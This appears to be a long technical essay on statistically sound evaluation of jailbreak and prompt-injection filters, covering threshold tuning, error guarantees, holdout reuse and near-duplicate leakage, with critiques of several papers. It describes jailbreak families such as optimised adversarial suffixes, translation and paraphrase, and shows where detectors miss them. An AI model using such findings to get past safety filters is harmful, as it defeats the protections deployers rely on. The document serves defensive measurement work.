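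Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove a similar result for linear regression in *Cross-validation*. Given the input variables, the cross-validated error is independent of the true error of the model fitted to the data at hand. It is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population. The same holds for a single split if the analyst then refits the model on all the data.

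Bates and colleagues also show that the usual confidence intervals around a cross-validated score can be much too narrow. The usual formula treats the errors on different prompts as independent. They are not, because with five folds, any two tuning sets share three of their four folds, and each prompt is scored in one round and used for tuning in the other four. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals designed to miss the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bates and colleagues correct the width with a method called nested cross-validation, but this differs from the procedure in the table above and does not address tuning.

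How much of this applies depends on what the team fits. A model with eleven times as many inputs as observations changes a lot when one observation changes. A threshold on a frozen filter is a single number, and it barely moves from fold to fold when there are hundreds of prompts and the budget allows dozens of false alarms. A team that trains a large classifier on a few hundred labelled prompts is much closer to the simulation and cannot rely on the usual interval.

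### Which threshold should ship?

For a frozen filter, it is normally best to set the final threshold by applying the same rule once more to all the prompts. This repeats the procedure that the pooled score measures, with slightly more data. The median of the fold thresholds would usually be almost the same number, but it comes from a different rule, which the pooled score does not strictly measure. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend taking the median of final estimates over repeated shuffles, which doesn't justify taking the median of the tuned settings.

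For a trained filter, the median is riskier. Each fold's threshold was set for that fold's weights, but the filter that ships usually has new weights, trained on all the data. If its scores run a little higher or lower than those of the fold filters, the median threshold will produce a different FPR. It is safer to repeat the whole procedure, including the inner split, by training the final filter on 85 percent of the prompts and setting its threshold on the other 15 percent. To measure the error rate of the exact filter and threshold that customers will use, the team has to score them on prompts that weren't used to train the filter or set the threshold, and cross-fitting can't replace that set.

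Cross-fitting also shows how much a cut-off varies from fold to fold. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tests a method for telling whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The original cut-offs came from the same 14 models used to evaluate the method, so the paper recalculates them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and classifying it with cut-offs from the other 13. The method classified ten of the 14 correctly. The cut-off for a pass, originally 3.5, ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, so a single model could change it substantially. The paper attributes one of the four errors to the model's label, since Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was labelled a pass although its behavioural compliance was 95 percent. That may well be right, but revising labels after seeing which ones the method got wrong is another form of tuning.

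### Gate AI's test, step by step

Goehausen and Sousa describe in unusual detail how they cross-fitted Gate, the detector whose re-tuned results appear in the previous section. They pool the 12,111 prompts of their 16 datasets and divide them into five folds of about 2,422. They set aside each fold in turn for scoring and split the other four, about 9,689 prompts, 85/15 into roughly 8,236 for training and 1,453 for tuning. Training runs for up to 800 rounds and stops early if the loss on the tuning set has not improved for 40. They also use the tuning set to choose the threshold with the highest F1, which they then apply to the fold set aside.

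| Fold | Threshold | F1 on the fold set aside | Best training round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 98.61% | 235 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 98.68% | 208 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.48% | 215 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 98.64% | 294 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 98.60% | 232 |

Up to this point the procedure is sound, because no prompt influences the weights or threshold used to classify it. The folds divide the data by row, however, so near-duplicates may fall in different folds, as a later section discusses. The average F1 over the five folds is 98.60 percent. Goehausen and Sousa also report 98.7 percent for a single threshold of 0.50, which is both the median of the five thresholds and the one they describe as maximising F1. The difference is about a tenth of a point, so selection optimism is evidently negligible for a rule that maximises F1 on this many prompts.

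Using the same inner set to stop training and to choose the threshold is a small weakness. Training stops at the round that works best on those 1,453 prompts, so their scores look slightly better than scores on new prompts would, and the threshold chosen on the same prompts may be slightly off. This can make the filter worse, but it can't inflate the F1 values in the table, because those come from a fold used for neither choice. Dividing the inner set in two would fix the problem but leave less data for each choice.

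The bigger problem is that the headline result, an F1 of 97.4 percent at an FPR of 1.0 percent, does not use the fold thresholds. In their section on operating points, Goehausen and Sousa describe searching the pooled out-of-fold predictions for the setting with the highest F1 whose FPR stays within 1 percent. Their results section and conclusion are consistent with that description. The headline figures come from the same 12,111 predictions, so the threshold was tuned on the data used to score it. But when discussing the comparisons with competitors, they write that the headline threshold came from the inner tuning data, "without seeing the per-source rows it is scored on". This contradicts their earlier description, and the copy on the company's website, also dated 27 May 2026, contains the same contradiction. They call the paper a working preprint and refer readers to the latest version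 for current figures, so a later revision may resolve the contradiction.

The error probably has little effect on the numbers. About 73 percent of the prompts are attacks, so roughly 3,260 are benign, and a 1 percent budget allows 32 false alarms. By the Beta calculation, a threshold set at that limit has an expected true FPR of about 1.01 percent, while the measured FPR is 0.98 percent. The real optimism may be somewhat larger because Goehausen and Sousa search over a "threshold combination" rather than a single cut-off, but it should still be small with this many prompts. The inner sets would have been a cleaner source for the threshold, but each contains only about 390 benign prompts. The budget would have allowed only three false alarms, and the threshold would have depended on a handful of prompts. Nested cross-validation would have solved both problems by basing each threshold on about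 2,600 benign prompts outside the scored fold.

The five fold thresholds range from 0.20 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are not tightly clustered, although Goehausen and Sousa describe them that way and take this as evidence that nothing leaked. Even stable thresholds would not have ruled out leakage, because near-duplicates running through all five folds would benefit each round equally and lead to similar thresholds. The F1, however, varies by only 0.2 points, probably because few prompts score between 0.20 and 0.65, so the threshold can move a long way without changing many verdicts. All five thresholds are also exact multiples of 0.05, which is odd for a search that is supposed to have tried every score observed in the inner set.

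F1 is also not very sensitive to false alarms on these data. At the threshold of 0.50, Gate catches 98.9 percent of attacks and flags 4.2 percent of benign prompts, or about 137. Doubling the false alarms to 274 would lower F1 only from 98.7 to 97.9 percent, because attacks outnumber benign prompts by nearly three to one. The five fold thresholds could therefore differ considerably in false-positive rate and still produce the F1 values in the table, which doesn't report that rate. The five false-positive rates would have been more useful than the F1 values to a buyer who cares mainly about false alarms.

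The large share of attacks also gives even a useless filter a high F1. A filter that flags every prompt catches all attacks, and its precision equals the share of attacks, 73 percent, so its F1 is 84.4 percent. Gate's F1 of 97.4 percent is 13 points higher.

Goehausen and Sousa also report 84.4 percent for a check in which they shuffle the labels and score Gate's existing predictions against them. They conclude that no row-identity leakage took place, meaning that Gate did not benefit from having seen the test prompts. But any filter would score at chance level on this check, even one that had memorised the correct answer to every test prompt, because its predictions would have no relation to labels shuffled afterwards. To detect memorisation, they would have to shuffle the labels first and retrain the filter on them, since a pipeline that lets test prompts into training could then reproduce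 even random labels. They mention that their software supports this version but leave it out of the routine check. The 84.4 percent is also higher than their own formula predicts. At a threshold of 0.50, Gate flags about 73 percent of all prompts, which should give an F1 of about 73 percent against shuffled labels. Flagging every prompt would give 84.4 percent, so the check's threshold may have been chosen to maximise F1 on the shuffled labels.

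### Software that catches tuning on the scoring set

Mistakes like the headline threshold are hard to spot in code because the line that divides the data is correct and the error is in later code. *foldguard*, a Python package first released in August 2026, checks for them while an evaluation runs. The user marks the scoring data once, and the package tracks it through later calculations. It allows code to compute metrics on marked data, but reports any line that uses marked data to fit a model, pick a maximum or decide which branch of the program to follow.

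Its documentation demonstrates three mistakes on artificial data. Choosing the best training checkpoint on the test data raised AUROC from 0.726 to 0.789, fitting the score calibration there raised it from 0.734 to 0.767, and choosing the threshold there raised F1 from 0.681 to 0.727. These gaps come from a single random seed, and the developer warns against reading much into their size. Four of ten further runs of the checkpoint example showed no gain, because the same checkpoint scored best on both the validation and test data.

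The developer also tried the package on 30 public evaluation pipelines, 23 of which had real leaks. It flagged the exact line in 15 of the 23, and in 20 after the developer rewrote the code in a form the package can follow. On the seven clean pipelines, it did not flag nested cross-validation or tuning on validation data, but it raised ten false alarms inside hand-written metric functions. The developer chose the pipelines and judged the results, so the detection rate on other people's code could well be lower.

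The package is built to flag steps such as choosing a threshold on pooled out-of-fold scores and then reporting F1 on the same scores, but only if the mark survives until then. Many common operations erase the mark, and the package cannot check training loops in PyTorch and Keras, which many filter developers use. It does not look for duplicate rows across folds. It also cannot detect a threshold that someone picked by looking at a plot, and it must also miss a judge prompt that someone rewrote after reading the test errors. A run without warnings is therefore weak evidence that a filter's score is clean, and a team still needs to record which examples it used for each choice.

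## How many held-out prompts does a promised error rate need?

A measured error rate is an estimate, and the true rate may be higher. A vendor who promises customers an FPR of at most 1 percent is making a claim about the true rate, and needs to know the chance that the claim is wrong. The number of held-out prompts needed depends on the promised limit, the number of false alarms the test allows and the number of filter versions the team tries.

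### The exact binomial bound

Suppose a team fixes its filter and threshold, then runs them on 299 new benign prompts without a false alarm. If the true FPR were 1 percent, each prompt would have a 99 percent chance of avoiding a false alarm. The chance of avoiding one on all 299 would be 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent, and a higher FPR would make it even lower. The team can therefore claim an FPR below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, meaning that a filter with an FPR of 1 percent or more would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time. To claim an FPR below 0.1 percent at the same confidence, the team needs 2,995 prompts without a false alarm. As a rule of thumb, no false alarms in n prompts supports a limit of about 3/n.

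If the filter raises k false alarms on n prompts, the upper limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the FPR at which k or fewer would occur with 5 percent probability. The table gives the number of benign prompts needed for two limits, and the chance that a filter whose true FPR is half the limit passes the test.

| False alarms allowed | Prompts for FPR below 1% | Prompts for FPR below 0.1% (rounded) | Chance that a filter at half the limit passes |
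|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,740 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,960 | 77% |

The 299-prompt test needs the fewest prompts, but it fails most filters whose true FPR is well below the limit. The team also has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it responds to a single false alarm in the first test by adding 174 prompts and applying the second row, a filter with a true FPR of 1 percent passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

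Gate's headline FPR of 0.98 percent does not guarantee a true rate below 1 percent. Even if its roughly 3,260 benign prompts were independent, 32 false alarms would only support an upper limit of about 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. A limit of 1 percent would require no more than about 23 false alarms on the same number of prompts.

The same formula works for missed attacks, with harmful prompts in place of benign ones. Promising to miss fewer than 1 percent of attacks requires testing 299 harmful prompts and catching all of them.

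### Learn then Test

The calculation above assumes that the team fixed the threshold beforehand. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to settings that a team chooses using the held-out prompts. For an FPR limit, the method has four steps.

1. List the candidate settings, and fix the limit (say 1 percent) and the acceptable chance of breaking it (say 5 percent).
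2. Count each candidate's false alarms on the held-out benign prompts and calculate a p-value, which is the probability of so few false alarms if the true FPR were exactly at the limit.
3. Correct for the number of tests, and keep the candidates whose p-values are still small enough.
4. Choose any candidate that passed. If none passed, the method returns no setting.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent by the number of candidates. With 20 judge prompts, each must pass at the 0.25 percent level, which requires 597 benign prompts without a false alarm instead of 299. The requirement grows more slowly as candidates are added, reaching 895 benign prompts for 400 candidates.

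Thresholds don't need this correction, because they have a natural order. The team starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one in order at the full 5 percent level, and stops at the first failure. With 1,049 benign prompts and a fine grid of thresholds, it stops at about the sixth-highest benign score, which leaves five false alarms. The Beta calculation from the section on selection optimism gives the same answer, since a threshold at that score has a 5 percent chance of a true FPR above 1 percent. A team with a frozen filter can therefore use the same benign prompts to tune its threshold and guarantee the FPR, as long as it accepts a measured rate of 0.48 percent rather than 1 percent.

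The guarantee covers all the passing candidates at once, so Angelopoulos and colleagues let the user pick the one that does best on another measure, even if that measure is computed on the same data. A team could take the passing judge prompt with the highest TPR, and the FPR limit would still hold. Selection would inflate the measured TPR, so the team should measure it again on separate harmful prompts.

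### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method with a weaker guarantee and a less strict requirement for the filter. The method keeps the average error within the limit, averaging over both the tuning set and the next prompt. For an FPR, the team picks the lowest threshold at which (false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit, which amounts to counting one extra prompt and assuming the filter flags it.

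The table applies three rules to the 500 benign prompts used as an example in the previous section, with a limit of 1 percent.

| Rule | False alarms allowed | Expected true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured FPR of at most 1% | 5 | 1.20% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 1.00% | 44% |
| Learn then Test at 95% confidence | 1 | 0.40% | 4% |

Conformal risk control removes selection optimism on average, but the threshold a particular team ships still has a 44 percent chance of exceeding the limit. The same spread appears in an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who set a 10 percent limit on the share of polyp tissue that an image model misses. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 images for tuning and 781 for testing, the average share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal,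 about 45 percent of the splits exceeded the limit.

A vendor that tunes a separate threshold for each of several hundred customers may be satisfied if the promised error rate holds on average across them, but a single customer would want the stronger promise that it holds for its own threshold.

Conformal risk control also needs an error that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. FPR has this property, because raising the threshold never adds a false alarm, but precision and F1 do not. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property, the error can exceed the method's limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to stability, meaning that adding one example hardly changes the chosen setting. This makes guarantees possible for some errors that lack the property. Learn then Test does not require it.

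### Certified judge prompts

Many judge models return only a verdict, so there is no threshold to certify. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify the judge prompt instead. They look for the prompt that flags the fewest benign examples while keeping the share of missed attacks within a set limit, at 90 percent confidence. They randomly split each dataset into 20 percent for writing prompts, 60 percent for certification and 20 percent for the final test. The certification set contains 903 attacks for BIPIA but only 149 for the smaller deepset collection.

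The first procedure, CPS, applies Learn then Test. A prompt optimiser writes 20 candidates from the training examples, and each must pass a test on the certification attacks at a significance level of 0.5 percent. For a 10 percent limit on missed attacks, the binomial formula gives a maximum of 5 misses among deepset's 149 attacks (3.4 percent) and about 67 among BIPIA's 903 (7.4 percent).

CPS could not certify any prompt in four of the twelve combinations of judge model, dataset and limit. Three of these failures were at the 10 percent limit. On deepset, the small certification set probably contributed. On BIPIA, the more likely cause is that the optimiser never produced a cautious enough prompt, because it maximises average accuracy. When used alone with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, the optimiser produced a prompt that missed 40 percent of BIPIA's attacks.

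The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in up to 20 rounds and uses earlier certification results to decide what to change. To keep the guarantee valid, it restricts access to the certification attacks with Guess and Check, a method from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019). CRISP calculates an upper limit from the training examples. If the certification attacks support that limit, CRISP receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise, it receives a coarsely rounded result and uses up part of a fixed budget. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve combinations.

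The table gives the BIPIA test results as missed attacks / FPR.

| Judge model | Limit on missed attacks | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 42% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 12% / 14% | 11% / 14% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 30% | 25% / 12% | 20% / 14% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | 1% / 22% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% | none certified | 14% / 15% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% |

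Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test set, but the false alarm rates are far above any budget discussed so far. The best of these prompts flags 11 percent of benign texts. With CRISP and gpt-5.4-mini, reducing false alarms to that rate lowers detection from 99 to 82 percent. A prompt can also meet its certificate with more false alarms than necessary. In the first row, CRISP's prompt has a miss rate 4 points lower than the CPS prompt's but raises more than twice as many false alarms. Jawad and colleagues leave joint limits on misses and false alarms for later work, although Learn then Test can handle several limits at once.

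The CRISP experiment was also repeated on 50 random redraws of BIPIA. With a 20 percent limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 redraws, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on the test data. With a 30 percent limit, all 50 stayed within the limit. The average miss rates were 9 and 15 percent, about half the limits, so the guarantee is conservative here. However, the redraws share many examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate datasets.

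### Reusing one held-out set

A team that releases a new filter version every month will want to reuse the same held-out set. The more the team learns from each test, the sooner the set stops giving reliable error estimates.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a counting argument. After b yes-or-no answers, a team can have arrived at no more than 2^b different next versions. A correction that covers all of them keeps the guarantee valid, whichever one the team wrote. The table applies this correction to a 1 percent FPR limit at 95 percent confidence and gives the number of benign prompts needed if none causes a false alarm.

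| How the team uses the held-out prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| One version | 299 |
| 20 versions, all written in advance | 597 |
| 20 versions, each written after learning whether the earlier ones passed | 1,678 |
| 20 versions, each with a new set | 11,940 |

If the team stops at the first version that passes, 597 prompts are enough even when it writes the versions one at a time, because the only feedback it acts on is a run of failures. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses similar counting for AI agents that revise themselves and test each revision on the same benchmark. The argument works only if the team sees nothing except pass or fail. If engineers read the falsely flagged prompts, they get far more than one bit of information, and there is no longer a useful limit on the number of possible next versions.

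Dwork and colleagues demonstrate the damage with artificial data. Their 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples each have a random label and 10,000 features unrelated to it, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. An analyst keeps the features that appear to correlate with the label in both sets, combines the 500 strongest, and scores the result on the held-out set again, for a reported accuracy of over 63 percent. Cross-validation would not help, as with Varma and Simon's artificial datasets.

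Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, lets users query the held-out set without revealing much of it. It compares a classifier's score on the training set with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores.

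Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment, but with a tolerance of 4 percentage points, which cannot distinguish an FPR of 1 percent from one of 5. Taken literally, its formal guarantee also requires about 113 million held-out prompts to keep 20 answers within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. By a standard bound, using a new set for each of the 20 answers would take about 670,000 prompts in total. Rogers and colleagues found more generally that such guarantees, which protect against an analyst who is trying to overfit, often do worse than simply splitting the data at realistic dataset sizes.

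In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler mechanism for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit repeatedly against the same hidden labels. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants can't exploit small random changes. To test it, they submitted sets of random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions, kept the sets that scored well, and combined them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder showed only a small one.

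The Ladder helps most when there are many submissions. With k submissions and n examples, its worst-case error grows like the cube root of log(k)/n, while an ordinary leaderboard's grows like the square root of k/n. Leaving out constants, 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples give a worst-case error of about 9 points for the Ladder and 32 for an ordinary leaderboard, but 20 submissions give about 7 for the Ladder and 4 for an ordinary leaderboard. A filter team that releases monthly gains little from the formal bound, although publishing only clear improvements is still sensible. The protection also weakens if one team submits under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

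Ordinary reuse often does less harm than these bounds allow. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition and found little overfitting under either scoring system. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews later studies in which researchers built new test sets for established benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. The paper also cites evidence that many answer categories limit overfitting from reuse. A safety filter usually has only two, so it gets less protection than an image classifier with hundreds.

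### What the guarantees assume

All these calculations require future prompts to come from the same source as the held-out ones. Conformal risk control needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out prompts and the next one is equally likely. The binomial bound and Learn then Test, as described here, need the slightly stronger condition that the prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Neither condition depends on how good the filter is, so the guarantees hold even for a bad filter.

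Prompts that share a template are not independent, so 299 near-duplicates provide much less evidence than 299 unrelated prompts. Jawad and colleagues removed exact duplicates before splitting but do not describe removing near-duplicates. Exchangeability fails when users or topics change after the test, and a later section examines how much this changes the FPR in real traffic.

Even when both conditions hold, the promised error rate applies to the overall mix of prompts, not to each group within it. If 30 of the 299 benign prompts are in Thai and none raises a false alarm, the Thai prompts alone support an FPR limit no lower than 9.5 percent.

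Attackers deliberately break exchangeability when they reword a blocked prompt and try again. Jawad and colleagues simulated this with 30 BIPIA attacks and up to 100 variants of each, counting an attack as missed if any variant got through. The judge prompt from the ordinary optimiser missed 80 percent of the attacks, compared with 33 percent in the standard test. CRISP's prompt for the 10 percent limit missed at most 7 percent, although its certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts. With the same judge model, CRISP's prompt for that limit flagged 42 percent of benign texts in the main test, so much of its resistance may come from flagging so many texts of all kinds.

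## How do near-duplicate prompts break a split, and does grouping them repair it?

Cross-fitting scores each prompt with settings chosen without it, but those settings may still depend on the prompt's near-duplicates. When a team shuffles its prompts into five folds, a prompt and its only near-duplicate, or sibling, land in different folds about 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier WildGuard example. A prompt with four siblings has at least one in another fold 99.8 percent of the time, because the chance that all four land in its own fold is (1/5)^4.

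### Where near-duplicates come from

People create near-duplicates by reusing one jailbreak template for many requests, or by running the same requests through many templates, as researchers do to compare wordings. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on twelve varied families of jailbreaks. In the SAA family, all 500 prompts contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffix, a string of text optimised to defeat a model's safety training. Another family translates requests into Zulu, and three more consist of persuasive paraphrases.

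Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, also notes that many attack collections reuse prompts from a small number of earlier ones. A team that pools several collections can therefore end up with the same prompt twice, sometimes with different labels. Goehausen and Sousa search their 16 datasets for prompts with conflicting labels and flag them for manual relabelling.

| Origin | What the siblings share | How a team can identify the group |
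|---|---|---|
| One template, many requests | The text around the request | Template name or overlapping text |
| One request, many templates | The request | Request number |
| Paraphrase or translation | The meaning | Original prompt or similarity of meaning |
| Chunks of one long document | Author, topic and formatting | Document number |
| Copying between collections | The whole text | Matching text |

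### When siblings help to fit the filter

A trained filter can memorise a template. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of attacks whose template appeared in its training data and 60 percent of attacks with a new template. If 90 percent of the scoring prompts use a template from the training data, the measured TPR is about 95 percent. That figure is correct for a stream of attacks with the same share of familiar templates, and some real attackers copy public jailbreaks. It is 35 points too high for attackers who write their own templates.

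An experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues shows how much siblings can matter. They study MTK, a detector that compares a language model's internal activations on a new prompt with its activations on 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts that were built like the SAA attacks but were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. After each change they refitted the detector and reset its threshold for an FPR of 5 percent. The table gives the TPR on SAA attacks for four language models, averaged over three sets of references.

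| Language model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |

Pooling SAA with other attacks and splitting the rows at random would have put SAA prompts in both the references and the test set. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, a researcher could then have reported near-perfect detection of SAA, even though MTK almost always misses it when the references contain no SAA examples. The size of the effect probably depends on how many near-duplicates of the test prompts are in the references. Here, they made up a quarter of the malicious references.

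The Mistral results show that siblings don't always help. MTK flags unusual patterns of activation rather than simply measuring how close a prompt is to known attacks. With the SAA-like references, its average TPR on the other eleven families also fell on Mistral, from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. A random split can therefore make a score too low as well as too high, although too high is more likely for an ordinary trained classifier.

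### When only the threshold is tuned

A threshold is a single number, so it cannot memorise prompts. Near-duplicates still provide less evidence than distinct prompts about where to set it, because they tend to get similar scores.

The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would measure an error rate as precisely as the grouped prompts do. For n prompts in groups of m, it equals n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the filter's errors on two prompts from the same group. With 500 benign prompts in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 500/8.2, or about 61. If the true FPR is 1 percent, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 500 independent prompts.

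Near-duplicates can also bring back the selection optimism that cross-fitting should remove. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 500 benign prompts form 50 groups of ten, with identical scores within each group. A 1 percent FPR budget allows five false alarms, but any threshold below the highest group's score causes at least ten. The team therefore has to set the threshold at that score, and measures an FPR of zero. A prompt from a new group has a 1/51 chance of outscoring all 50 groups, so the expected true FPR is 2.0 percent, twice the budget.

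Ordinary five-fold cross-fitting doesn't reveal the problem. About eight of the ten prompts in the highest-scoring group fall in the four tuning folds, where the budget allows only four false alarms. The threshold therefore stays at that group's score, so the group's remaining prompts in the scored fold aren't flagged either.

| How the team measures FPR | Result |
|---|---|
| On the prompts that set the threshold | 0.0% |
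| Cross-fitting with individually shuffled prompts | 0.0% in about 97 of 100 shuffles |
| Cross-fitting with whole groups | 2.4% on average |
| Expected true FPR on new groups | 2.0% |

Keeping groups whole gives a slight overestimate because each threshold is tuned on 40 groups instead of 50. Real near-duplicates rarely get identical scores, so the error from shuffling them individually will usually be smaller than in this example.

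When near-identical harmful prompts score close to a threshold, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many of them a filter catches, as the SAA attacks show. With a threshold set for a 5 percent FPR on real users' prompts, MTK on Llama-2 catches 57 of the 500 SAA prompts (11.4 percent) and wrongly flags 27 of 500 other benign prompts (an FPR of 5.4 percent). A slightly lower threshold catches all 500 SAA prompts and wrongly flags 38 of the benign ones (an FPR of 7.6 percent).

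If the 500 attacks were independent, the TPR of 11.4 percent would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. That is far too small, because a different sample of benign tuning prompts could have moved the threshold enough to catch most of the family. Tehabsim and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting this result with Llama-3, where MTK misses SAA much more consistently. Changing the reference prompts can have the same all-or-nothing effect, as on Mistral, where TPR on SAA ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on which references they drew, with the test prompts held fixed.

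They also checked whether the shared request was responsible. They built SAA-850, which combines 850 different harmful requests with the SAA template and existing suffixes. At the same thresholds, MTK caught 11.2 percent of these prompts on Llama-2, 0.7 percent on Llama-3 and 1.8 percent on Vicuna, almost the same as for the original family. On Mistral it caught 99.9 percent. When they removed the suffixes, MTK caught 93.5 percent on Llama-2 and 96.9 percent on Llama-3, but only 6.7 percent on Vicuna. For the two Llama models, then, the suffix accounts for most of the misses.

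This affects what should count as a group. Grouping SAA-850 by request would produce 850 groups of one, although the attacks share a construction and the detector gives almost all of them the same result. SAA-850 uses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and MTK's reference prompts include 100 from the same collection. About 100 of SAA-850's requests were therefore probably among the references in plain form. MTK still caught only about six of the 850 attacks on Llama-3, so sharing a request with a reference prompt helped it little.

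### What checks for overlap have found

Some papers take training and test prompts from related collections without describing any check for overlap. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) train a small classifier on the public Jailbreak Classification dataset and use its scores to decide which layers of a language model to skip when a prompt looks like a jailbreak. They test the method on 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts from a second collection, In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. It blocks 78 of the jailbreaks and leaves 94 of the benign prompts unaffected.

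According to its description, the training dataset takes its jailbreaks from that second collection. Kadali and Papalexakis give this as a reason for choosing the collection, because it makes the two evaluations consistent. They call the test prompts distinct from the training data but don't describe removing shared prompts. The classifier may therefore have been trained on some of the 100 test jailbreaks. Comparing the two files would show how many, if any.

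Narendra tests his detector, which reads the internal activations of an existing safety filter, on sources that supplied no training data. To qualify, a source can have at most 5 percent of its prompts share 13 or more consecutive words with any other source of the same class (attack or benign). He also compares prompts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and at most 5 percent of a source's prompts can have a nearest match elsewhere with a similarity of at least 0.85. After screening more than 30 datasets, he audited 14, and all passed.

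Each test can catch duplicates that the other misses. The word test looks for shared runs of 13 words, so it misses even exact copies of shorter prompts, which the embedding test catches. But the word test can find a passage shared by two long texts that differ in overall meaning. Neither test compares attack sources with benign ones, so an email with an injected instruction could pass even if a benign source contained the same email without the instruction.

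A limit of 5 percent allows only a modest error. If a filter catches 70 percent of new attacks and every copied one, copies in 5 percent of the test set raise its measured TPR to 71.5 percent. The limit doesn't cover duplicates within a source, but these can't leak across the split because the split never divides a source.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study what happens to a small classifier when the language model whose activations it reads is updated. In the first phase they removed exact duplicates before splitting the prompts, and in the second they kept each cluster of near-duplicates in one split. They still report eight pairs of prompts across splits that differed only in capital letters or spacing, three of them between the training and evaluation data. Their smaller evaluation sets have 4,000 prompts, so three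 matches can hardly affect the results. Near-duplicates with a changed word could still be present in the first phase.

They found a much larger overlap in another part of the study, where they fine-tuned a language model on HH-harmless, a collection of conversations about harmful topics. Before training, they removed 7,598 examples whose opening prompt also appeared in their data splits. But the check covered only the prompt field, and later user turns in the remaining conversations contained 763 items from those splits, including 7.9 percent of the benign evaluation prompts and 6.1 percent of the harmful ones.

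Shire and Kim repeated the analysis after removing a wider set of 826 items. Fine-tuning on HH-harmless still disturbed the classifier's error rates more than fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. But one secondary result changed sharply. In the safety-related fine-tunes, their test for harmful updates correctly cleared 98.7 percent of the unaffected cases before the removal and 78.4 percent after it. They tested one explanation, which failed, and say they do not know the cause.

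Fomin also audited his 18 datasets for near-duplicates across collections. For the tests that leave out one dataset at a time, he merged Gandalf's 114 prompts into a larger collection, Mosscap, because both use the same system prompts in a password-guarding game. Leaving out only one of them would have kept closely related prompts in the training data. His ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles individual prompts, so related prompts can still end up in both the training and test data.

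### Linking prompts by their text

A team has to find near-duplicates before it can keep them together. A common method cuts each prompt into shingles, which are overlapping strings of, say, five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either. "How to pick a lock" and "how to pick a safe" share ten of 18 shingles (ignoring capitals), so their similarity is 0.56.

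Comparing every pair of prompts becomes slow as the number of prompts grows. The 12,111 prompts in Gate's evaluation form about 73 million pairs. MinHash finds likely matches without comparing every pair.

1. Apply a hash function, which turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and keep the smallest number for each prompt. The chance that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, s.
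2. Repeat with other hash functions until each prompt has, say, 100 numbers.
3. Divide the 100 numbers into b = 20 bands of r = 5.
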